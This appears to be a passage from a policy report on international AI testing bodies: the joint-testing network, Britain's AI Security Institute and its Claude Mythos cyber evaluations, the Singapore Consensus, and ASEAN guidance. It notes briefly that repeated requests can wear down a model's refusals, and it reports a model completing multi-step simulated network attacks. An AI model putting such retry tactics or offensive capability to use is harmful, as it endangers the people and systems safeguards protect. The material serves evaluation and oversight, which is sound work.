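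The testers also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One of the two models did clearly worse at high temperatures, while the other's results hardly changed. Doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes, but the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* cautions that this may not hold for more capable models. Some failures had nothing to do with the models. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone spoiled four out of ten attempts.

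Two institutes can also run the same test and report very different figures if one counts single attempts and the other counts a task as solved when any of several attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so an institute that allows ten attempts could correctly report a success rate of about 89%, while one that counts single attempts could correctly report 20%.

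Over a whole benchmark, the gap depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task, it will solve about 89% of them at least once in ten attempts. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 20% after ten attempts. In the third exercise, the two models solved 49% and 57% of the easier tasks on some of their ten attempts but not on others, so the counting method made a large difference. Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider reporting success over several attempts.

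Which figure is more useful depends on who will use the model. A hacker can try ten times and needs to succeed only once, so the higher figure is the better measure of the danger. The lower figure is more useful to a bank that wants an agent to do a job properly the first time. Repeated attempts also make safeguards less reliable. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

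A model's score also depends on which questions happen to be chosen. A model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly would probably score between 74% and 89% on other questions of the same kind, according to the Canadian institute's paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED). Another model that scores 87 on the same test may therefore be no better.

### The first shared guidance

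After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members agreed on eight general principles. For example, testers should decide in advance what a test is for and report how uncertain their results are. The members also listed five questions they had not agreed how to answer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. By their meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they had turned the principles into a manual, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build.

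The manual builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US standards agency's guidance on automated benchmark tests, and refers readers to it for much of the detail. It adopts three aims from that guidance: comparable results, tests that resemble real use, and controlled costs. The Network added more advice for outside testers, especially on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do.

To make results comparable, the manual recommends that testers always score answers in the same way, though they need not always give every model the same prompt. They should keep the prompt fixed if they want to know how well it works, but look for the one that suits each model best if they want to know the most that model can do, because a model may do badly only because the prompt doesn't suit it. This distinction would have helped in the first joint test.

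This freedom creates a risk that a tester who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score goes up will only find instructions that suit those particular questions. The manual therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for exploring, roughly 70–80% for refining the instructions, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. Testers should also record which company hosted the model, since the same model can perform worse on one company's servers than on another's.

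The manual's advice is sensible, but it covers only a small part of testing: existing automated tests, which mostly measure ability. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave or whether it makes a person better at something dangerous. These matter most for the severe risks named at Bletchley and Seoul. For now the manual will probably help a ministry choosing a chatbot more than an institute examining a frontier model. The members intend to turn to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

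Several members published their own papers on the questions left open in San Diego. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) starts from the fact that people rarely use a model alone, but rather a product that a company has built around it with its own data, filters and tools. If a model invents facts, a customer-service chatbot built on it may invent a refund policy, and an agent may pay out the wrong refund. The paper recommends testing the whole product under realistic conditions and deciding beforehand which failures are unacceptable, however well the product does otherwise. It notes, however, that such results are hard to compare between products, so the most realistic tests may be the least useful to the Network, which aims for comparable results.

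The Canadian paper argues that testers should publish as much as they safely can, including any ties to the developer, but withhold questions about weapons and methods for breaking safeguards. They should also withhold some ordinary test questions, because developers may otherwise train later models on them. The paper suggests that testers could share sensitive findings with trusted bodies instead of publishing them, and gives the Network's members as an example. If testers shared findings with the Network, a country with a small institute could learn of a danger it could not have found itself.

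The French paper may be the most useful one for institutes with little money. It advises them to work out first what decision a test should inform, for whom, and which result would change it. They can then start with a cheap test and do more thorough testing only if it finds something. This way, a small institute need not copy the British one and could concentrate on the few decisions its own government has to make.

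### A network without "safety" in its name

In San Diego, the members also adopted the new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press focused on the removal of the word "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

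Neither the British nor the American government said publicly that the United States had asked for this, but people understandably suspect it. The US government had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Britain, however, had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name even before the American change.

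People who think the network has lost its purpose can point to the difference between its founding text and its 2026 manual. In 2024 the members wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and reduce harm, and they planned to work on shared ways of interpreting test results. The manual is about trust and the adoption of AI, and it explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results. That is a real retreat, because governments need to agree on how to measure a model's abilities and also need some shared idea of which results should worry them.

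On the other hand, the new name describes the Network's work more accurately than the old one did, because the members had concentrated on methods from the start. In all three joint tests, held under the old name, they gave less weight to the results than to what they learned about testing. In Paris they warned readers not to read the second exercise as a judgement on whether any model was unsafe or fit for release.

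The United States is also worth keeping in the network. Most of the leading developers are American, and the manual is based on American guidance. Even in the third exercise, which the US did not take part in, the testers used an American version of the harder hacking tasks. The other nine members could still have written a manual without the US, but American companies might well have followed a different one.

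If the members gave up the network's old name as a concession, they got common methods and little else in return. Membership gave the other nine no special protection when the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The concession still seems reasonable, since keeping the old name would not have given them access either. The network lost more by dropping its work on interpreting results, which the members could resume under any name.

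### No power over companies or members, and no China

The Network cannot make a company submit a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. Its joint tests mostly avoided the need for submissions by using models with published weights, which members can test without the developer's permission. In the reports on the second and third exercises, the members hid which model had received which score. This probably made it easier to cooperate, but a hospital or a ministry cannot use the results to choose a safer model, and the developer of a less safe model avoids embarrassment.

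Companies arrange tests of unreleased frontier models separately with individual institutes. In the week of the San Francisco launch, the American and British institutes published results from "separate but complementary tests" of an Anthropic model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The Network's other eight members took no part in these tests. The Network cannot require its members to share their findings or take part in joint tests.

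China, India and Brazil are not members of the Network. The members can still test many Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. But Chinese testers did not help write the manual and have no reason to follow it, so a Chinese institute and a Network member could report very different figures for the same model. There might then be no joint effort to find out why, like the one the Americans and Singaporeans made in 2024. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks report in *AISN #82* (2026), but the other nine members are not part of it.

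## Britain's AI Security Institute and its bilateral agreements

Britain's AI Security Institute often has unreleased models to test, unlike the Network it belongs to. Britain has little of the computing power behind frontier AI. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's total, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Britain could, however, offer developers a team that was good at finding out what their models can do.

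### A government team that companies let in

The government turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. At a UK parliamentary hearing, a committee chair complained about the team's "continual name changes". The name changed again in February 2025, when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" to stress risks such as cyberattacks and weapons.

The Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) described the institute as the world's first and largest of its kind. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the institute now has more than 100 technical specialists. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it pays less than private companies but has still attracted very good researchers.

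Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). In the autumn of 2026 the government set aside £500 million on top of an earlier £200 million, but that money also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute's own budget is hard to determine.

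The AI Security Institute describes itself on its website as a directorate of a government department. It has no statute of its own, so ministers could change its mission or close it without asking Parliament.

Developers agree to give the institute access to their models before release. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models, and a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Developers benefit too, since the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the institute has also run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it can compare each new model with its predecessors. A government that founded an institute today would need years to build such a record.

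### The Claude Mythos test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided against releasing it publicly because attackers could misuse it. The company reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, and let about fifty trusted organisations use it to repair their own software. Calling a product too dangerous for public release also advertises it, so other governments had good reason to want an independent assessment.

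The AI Security Institute had early access to the model and gave it two kinds of test, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first consisted of hacking puzzles like those in the Network's third joint exercise. No model could solve any of the institute's expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them.

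A real attack takes many such steps in a row, so the institute had also built simulated networks. One of them, called "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, from a first look around to full control. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the attack, which it did three times, and it averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

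Mythos failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial plant. But it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack a small, poorly defended company on its own once someone had given it access to the network. The tests did not show whether it could break into a well-defended one. The institute also expected better results with a larger budget, because the model was still making progress when it reached the limit.

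A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones six times out of ten and Cooling Tower three times (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance, since each version had only ten attempts. The Cooling Tower results are more informative because no model had finished it before.

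### How other governments responded

Three weeks after the Mythos announcement, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told reporters that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. She wanted to work with other middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, and promised to publish best practice on evaluation at the Network's July meeting. She added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

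The US government, which had shown little interest in AI safety, began to reconsider. In early May it was weighing whether to have the Pentagon test any model that federal, state or local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). In June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. By August officials had drafted rules for vetting models but planned to show them only to participating companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

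The British test's contribution to this is hard to judge, because Anthropic's announcement would probably have alarmed Washington anyway. The test mattered more to governments that had no access to Mythos and could not check Anthropic's claims. The blogger foxphilip argued in *5 Takes on Mythos* that middle powers were losing access to a strategically important capability. The institute could not give them the model, but it published an independent measurement and advice on how to respond. Most of that advice was ordinary security practice, such as installing updates, restricting access and keeping good logs.

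### Inspect, a tool that anyone can use

The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. A tester supplies the tasks, decides which tools the model may use and sets a rule for marking the answers. Inspect then runs the attempts and records what happened. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States.

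Shared software removes some of the accidental differences that caused problems in the Network's first joint test. It also gives Britain some influence over how others test, because people who adopt a tool tend to keep its default settings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard for commercial testing of AI products if the government keeps paying for its upkeep. That would lower costs for new testing firms and help British ones, whose staff could work closely with Inspect's developers.

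### Agreements with the United States, Canada and Norway

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety in April 2024, when both countries' institutes were new. Britain and Canada began a similar partnership that May and renewed it on 13 October 2026, as described in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 12 November.

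| | United States, 2024 | Canada, 2026 | Norway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Planned a common approach to testing | Will work on compatible security standards | Will explore joint work on international standards |
| Information | Planned to share findings on capabilities and risks | Will improve sharing, partly through Five Eyes channels | Will explore sharing best practice and knowledge of risks |
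| Staff exchange | To explore | To explore | None mentioned |
| Joint tests | At least one intended, on a publicly available model | To explore | None mentioned |

Only the agreement with the United States included a promise that outsiders could verify, which was to run a joint test. The two institutes did so within eight months, when they tested Llama 3.1 with Singapore.

Britain and Canada wrote that they "will" develop compatible standards, share more information and set up regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them. These are firm commitments, but they have no dates or quantities. In a year it should be possible to tell whether the regular exchanges are taking place, but probably not whether either side is learning much from them. The governments were more cautious about staff exchanges and coordinated tests, which they are only "exploring". Two and a half years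 earlier, Britain and the United States had used similar wording about exchanging staff.

The most useful part of the Canadian agreement may be the reference to Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Institutes cannot publish detailed findings about how a model helps with an attack, but Five Eyes members already have secure channels for sharing them. Most of the Network's members, such as Japan and Kenya, are outside the group. The United States belongs to it, however, so these channels may be less useful when Britain and Canada want to discuss a model that the US government would rather keep to itself.

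The Norwegian statement is much weaker. Ministers "committed to explore" six "potential areas", which range from chips and defence to research funding. The institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share best practice on testing, with help from the two countries' cybersecurity agencies. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations, and any cooperation depends on available resources. Its firmest commitment is that the ministers will stay in regular contact. The ministers also mentioned Norway's clean energy, which data centres need, and hoped to work together on computing infrastructure.

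Britain did not promise Canada or Norway access to the unreleased models that developers share with the institute. The two countries may learn of Britain's findings sooner, but they cannot check them independently before a model's release.

### When Washington wanted to test first

Britain's agreement with the United States helped little in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a group of American organisations. ITPro reported that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released further models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

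Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had held meetings about Mythos in the spring. An official told Politico that the government made the request "because they're American companies" and because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

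If a model can find holes in government software, it makes some sense for a government to try it on its own software first. But early testing is useful to Britain for the same reason, and if the American review lasts until launch day, Britain has no time left for its own.

British ministers raised the matter with the companies and the US government at the UN General Assembly in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan told Parliament that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

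Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two press reports. It lasted nearly six weeks if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The outcome was a big win for Britain, as Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, but few other middle powers could have obtained it, and the White House can make the same request again.

### Would a law secure access?

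The main objection to Britain's approach is that the institute can test only what companies choose to show it. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this point in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The committee praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give early access to models, disclose incidents, or act when the institute considers a model more dangerous than they do. It listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models and to stop a release.

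The government once seemed to agree, telling an earlier committee that it would put the institute on a statutory footing and consult on binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A statutory footing would protect the institute from a future minister who wanted to close it, but would not by itself oblige a developer to hand over a model.

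The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute favours legislating in stages. It accepts that Britain may eventually need a regulator for frontier AI, but notes that the science of AI risk is still young and that ministers could hold powers in the meantime.

On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on independent testing, arguing that developers in the United States and China might keep their newest models out of Britain (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, 2026; Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

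Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and Britain does not, so the difference of four percentage points suggests that companies rarely abandon a market over regulation. But the EU is a much larger market, so a company might give up Britain more easily.

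The same government has sought some powers over AI developers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith reads the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A developer could come under the law if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

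Much depends on the detailed rules, and the government still has to consult industry on them. MPs debated changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and at the end of the month the government was still promising to pass it.

A power to demand models would have helped little in September. Anthropic and OpenAI would have faced a British order that contradicted an American request, and they have far more to lose in the United States. The White House has also begun to approve which partners can use some frontier models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A British law would be more useful against a company that hides an incident or ignores a serious finding, if the company sells enough in Britain to care about a fine. That is a good reason to pass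 such a law, but the law would not make the institute independent of Washington.

### What the institute can do without early access

The institute can always test models with published weights. It found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If American developers denied the institute access to their models, it could still test the ones any hacker can download, which are about half a year behind the frontier. Those tests would come too late to fix a flaw before a model's first release, but often early enough to warn hospitals and banks.

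Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should rely less on early access and do more research on neglected problems. These include verification, which means checking developers' claims independently, and finding ways to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. They think the institute could act as an honest broker on such questions because it belongs to neither AI superpower. Narayan has said that the government will explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help with verification.

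A country must also act on test results to benefit from them. Narayan said in September that countries must strengthen their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). In two pilot programmes, British officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments. A government needs access to good models for this kind of work, but it does not need access before everyone else.

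The institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the growing risks of AI in a letter. Soon afterwards, on 30 November, he offered the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents the offer alongside Britain's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency.

The offer could make it harder for companies to refuse the institute access. If ten governments relied on its findings when deciding which models to buy, a developer that refused would have to explain why to all ten. But those governments would depend on access that Washington has already interrupted once, and Britain might need a developer's consent before sharing what it had learned about an unreleased model. Burnham's office did not specify which countries would get help, or what kind. Training, help with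 Inspect and joint tests of models with published weights would be a good start, because neither a company nor the White House can easily take those away.

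## Singapore and ASEAN: cooperation in Southeast Asia

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people and has no frontier AI developer. Britain's institute gets much of its influence from testing unreleased models, whereas Singapore has relied more on hosting meetings and drafting texts that other countries can accept. It has done this both for AI researchers from around the world, including Americans and Chinese, and for the other ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

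### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which problems in AI safety most need research. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published the result as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

The eight-member planning committee included Dawn Song and Stuart Russell from Berkeley, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and professors Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, as did researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Britain, Japan and South Korea sent people from their safety institutes, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the US government's institute. Everyone spoke in a personal capacity, which made it easier for people from rival countries and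 companies to take part but means that the text does not bind their employers or governments.

Before the meeting, the committee wrote a draft that drew on the International AI Safety Report and existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's institute. All participants received the draft, and the organisers revised it several times in response to written comments and discussions at the meeting. The final version sets out "points of broad consensus", so contributors need not agree with every line.

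Song and colleagues divide safety research into three areas:

- **Risk assessment** asks how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of AI's effects on society, and secure facilities where outsiders can examine a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** covers specifying what a system should do, building it accordingly and checking that it does so.
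- **Control** covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

These areas overlap. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can belong to development or to control, depending on whether the filter counts as part of the system.

The organisers looked for work that competitors could share without giving up much. Their example is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information because a crash harms the whole industry. In AI, they suggest that companies and countries could cooperate on risk thresholds, evaluations and ways to verify one another's claims. The comparison is imperfect because some AI safety work also gives a developer an advantage. A test that measures how well a model can hack also shows its developer how to make it better at hacking, and making an agent more reliable makes it a more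 valuable product.

The meeting also left out policy research, so participants didn't have to agree on whether governments should license frontier models or slow their development, questions that would probably have divided them. The drawback is that the resulting text identifies research for funders to support but includes no funding commitments or deadlines.

### A second meeting, and a fourth area

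Singapore repeated the exercise on 18 and 19 May 2026, this time with participants from 13 countries. The new contributors included staff from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and an official from India's IT ministry. Alibaba had not signed the Seoul commitments, and India is not a member of the Network of testing institutes, so Singapore reached people whom other forms of cooperation had missed.

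*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) added a fourth research area, societal resilience, which had been a subsection of "control" a year earlier. It was added because growing misuse had shown that preventing harm was not enough. Models with published weights, whose safeguards people could remove, were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. Research on resilience includes ways to patch software faster, screen orders for synthetic DNA and share reports of serious incidents.

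A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. For example, "least privilege" means that an agent gets only the access it needs for its task, and "interruptibility" means that a person can stop it. For each principle, the report describes relevant governance texts from places including the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, so that a company can see where the texts overlap.

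There is little evidence that the first consensus changed how much anyone spends on safety. The 2026 edition states that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. It also finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and calls for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers use them. This is awkward for a research agenda, because it means part of the problem lies in the policy questions the organisers had left out.

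### Singapore's institute and its tools

Singapore designated an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit, according to the university's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries, sets the policy and deals with other countries.

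The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* mentions a grant of S$50 million, from October 2022, to the centre that later became the institute. The grant covers all the centre's work on trust in digital technology, including data sharing. The institute's own budget must be a good deal smaller than that of Britain's institute.

With less money, Singapore's safety institute has specialised in agents and in languages other than English. It has co-led the Network's joint tests, translated safety benchmarks with Japan, studied with Canada how consistently models grade answers in different languages, and tested with South Korea whether agents leak data during routine tasks. It also runs workshops for neighbouring countries and contests in which participants try to make models misbehave.

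Singapore offers two free testing tools. Moonshot tests AI models and applications, and the institute used it in the Network's multilingual test of agents. AI Verify, which IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* calls an "AI governance testing framework & toolkit", helps a company check its own system. It combines technical tests, such as those for fairness and robustness, with questions about how the company manages the system.

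A foreign company has little reason to learn a small country's framework if it must start again elsewhere, so Singapore has mapped its framework onto those of others. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches items in AI Verify with those in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company that has documented its tests for AI Verify can look up which parts of the American framework it has already covered and which remain.

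Mapping takes little effort, and neither country has to change its rules or recognise the other's decisions. But a match shows only that two frameworks cover the same subject. Both may require companies to test for robustness, while one sets a much harder test. Finding such differences means running both tests on the same system, as the Network did in its first exercise.

### Why ASEAN writes guides

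ASEAN has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Its charter requires them to make decisions by consultation and consensus and not to interfere in one another's internal affairs.

ASEAN decides by consensus, which gives every government a veto, so drafters can ask for no more than the most reluctant member will accept. Members also differ greatly in what they can do on AI. Singapore has a testing institute, while Myanmar has been in a civil war since the 2021 coup and Timor-Leste joined only in October 2025. If ASEAN required every member to test the models its government uses, several could not comply.

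ASEAN's principle of non-interference limits what it can do after adopting a text. A regional body that inspected how a member's police used facial recognition, or published a ranking of members that had ignored a guide, would be judging a government's conduct at home. ASEAN's AI texts therefore mostly offer advice, and each government decides whether and how to follow it.

| Text | Date | Subject | Legal force |
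|---|---|---|---|
| Guide on AI Governance and Ethics | February 2024 | Responsible use of conventional AI | Voluntary |
| Expanded guide | January 2025 | Generative AI | Voluntary |
| Responsible AI Roadmap | January 2025 | Steps for members up to 2030 | Voluntary |
| Declaration on an AI safety network | October 2025 | Cooperation on AI safety | Voluntary |
| Digital Economy Framework Agreement | Signed November 2026 | Digital trade, payments, data and cybersecurity | Treaty, expected in force in early 2027 |

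Singapore led the drafting of the 2024 guide and consulted the other members, foreign governments and companies, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. Leading the drafting gave Singapore a way to spread its own approach without outvoting other members, and the guide closely follows its Model AI Governance Framework. Both cover the same four main topics: who in an organisation is responsible for an AI system, how far people should be involved in its decisions, how to manage its data and operation, and how to communicate with those it affects.

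The guide recommended a regional working group, which ASEAN set up in March 2024, chaired by IMDA. The group then wrote the expanded guide, which covers six risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and disinformation. It also discusses the risks of highly advanced models. Companies outside the region develop those models, so ASEAN members can address these risks mainly as buyers and regulators.

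### The ASEAN AI safety network

Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN in 2025, wanted a body specifically for AI safety. Digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and Malaysia's digital ministry then studied its feasibility and consulted the other members, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). On 26 October, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration to establish the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe.

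CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* explains that the network is voluntary and non-binding and respects national sovereignty. Its tasks are to share knowledge, coordinate research and support members that are developing safeguards. The declaration also gives civil society a role, alongside companies and universities. ASEAN's leaders left the network's operating rules and funding to their ministers.

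The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the digital ministers endorsed the declaration and Malaysia announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which the ministers adopted that month, describes the network as a "supporting mechanism" and puts the existing working group in the lead. Singapore chairs that group, which directs cooperation on AI. The arrangement gives both countries a stake, but it could also slow decisions.

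The Hanoi declaration mentions the network once and gives no budget, staff numbers or work programme. According to ASEAN, its secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, spoke at the time of a network "that will be established this year". In July, ASEAN's *Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026) called the declaration "a crucial step". There is little public evidence that the network has since run tests or research of its own. By contrast, the international Network of testing institutes had finished its first joint test by the time it launched, though it could draw on several institutes that already had staff and money.

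### Do voluntary guides help?

One advantage of voluntary guides is that countries can agree on them quickly. ASEAN began negotiating the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in September 2023, and ministers signed it on 14 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). In those three years, ASEAN published both AI guides and agreed to set up the safety network. Countries with few experts can also take part from the start and learn from the others, whereas a demanding treaty might have kept them out until they could comply.

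The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written with a business advisory council in the Philippines, also favours non-binding regional principles. It argues that detailed technical rules soon become obsolete, and that governments should first check whether existing laws on banking, health or consumer protection cover a problem. The US-ASEAN council represents large American companies, which have an obvious interest in light rules, but the advice to start with existing laws makes sense for a ministry with few AI specialists.

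Companies also help train the officials who will supervise them. In 2025, IMDA held one of the working group's meetings together with a Microsoft seminar, and another with a training programme for policy leaders that involved Google. Countries with small budgets may welcome the help, but officials should also learn from people with no commercial interest in AI.

The guides' main weakness is that a government can endorse them and then do nothing. Members do not have to report their progress, so it is hard to know how much they use the guides. Malaysia published its own voluntary guidelines in September 2024, seven months after the first ASEAN guide. This is consistent with the hope that regional advice leads to national action, although Malaysia may well have planned its guidelines anyway.

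Vietnam went much further with an AI law that took effect on 1 March 2026, the first comprehensive one in Southeast Asia according to Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*. Like the EU's AI Act, it sorts systems by the harm they can do and sets stricter requirements, such as testing, documentation and human oversight, for riskier ones. Two days before the law took effect, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google asked for an 18-month delay. Vietnam went ahead, but gave systems already in use 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

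ASEAN's guides were meant to bring national AI rules closer together, but companies now face legal duties in Vietnam and mostly recommendations in neighbouring countries. Vietnam's parliament passed the region's strictest AI rules, which resemble European law more than ASEAN's advice. Supporters of the guides can say that they left Vietnam free to do so. Two years after the first guide, the business council still lists fragmented governance among the region's problems.

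Kashyap suggests that, while companies are preparing to comply, governments should clarify what suppliers must disclose, which records banks and hospitals must keep, and who responds when a model fails. ASEAN could turn these points into a common form. A Vietnamese hospital could use it to comply with the law, a Cambodian hospital could use it voluntarily, and the supplier would have to answer the questions only once.

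The digital economy agreement also shows that ASEAN members can agree on binding rules by consensus. They accepted legal commitments where they expected more trade in return. The benefits of AI safety rules are less certain, and a member that adopts them may fear losing investment to its neighbours. ASEAN would probably find it easier to agree on duties that are easy to meet and help everyone, such as warning one another about incidents, than on a regional version of Vietnam's law.

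### The African Union's strategy

The African Union faces the same problem with 55 members. Its Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy for 2025 to 2030 in July 2024. Like ASEAN's guides, the strategy creates no legal duties and depends on national governments to act. It puts more emphasis on development, including skills, computing infrastructure and African data, while ASEAN's first guide is mostly about how organisations should use AI responsibly. This emphasis makes sense because advice on managing AI systems is of limited use to countries that lack the electricity and computers to run them.

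The African Union also adopted a treaty in a related field, the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data, in 2014. It needed fifteen ratifications and entered into force only in 2023. A treaty on frontier models that took as long could be out of date before it took effect. This is a good reason to start with a voluntary strategy, as long as someone checks what members have done with it. Neither organisation yet has an independent body that does this for AI.

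### A new chair every year

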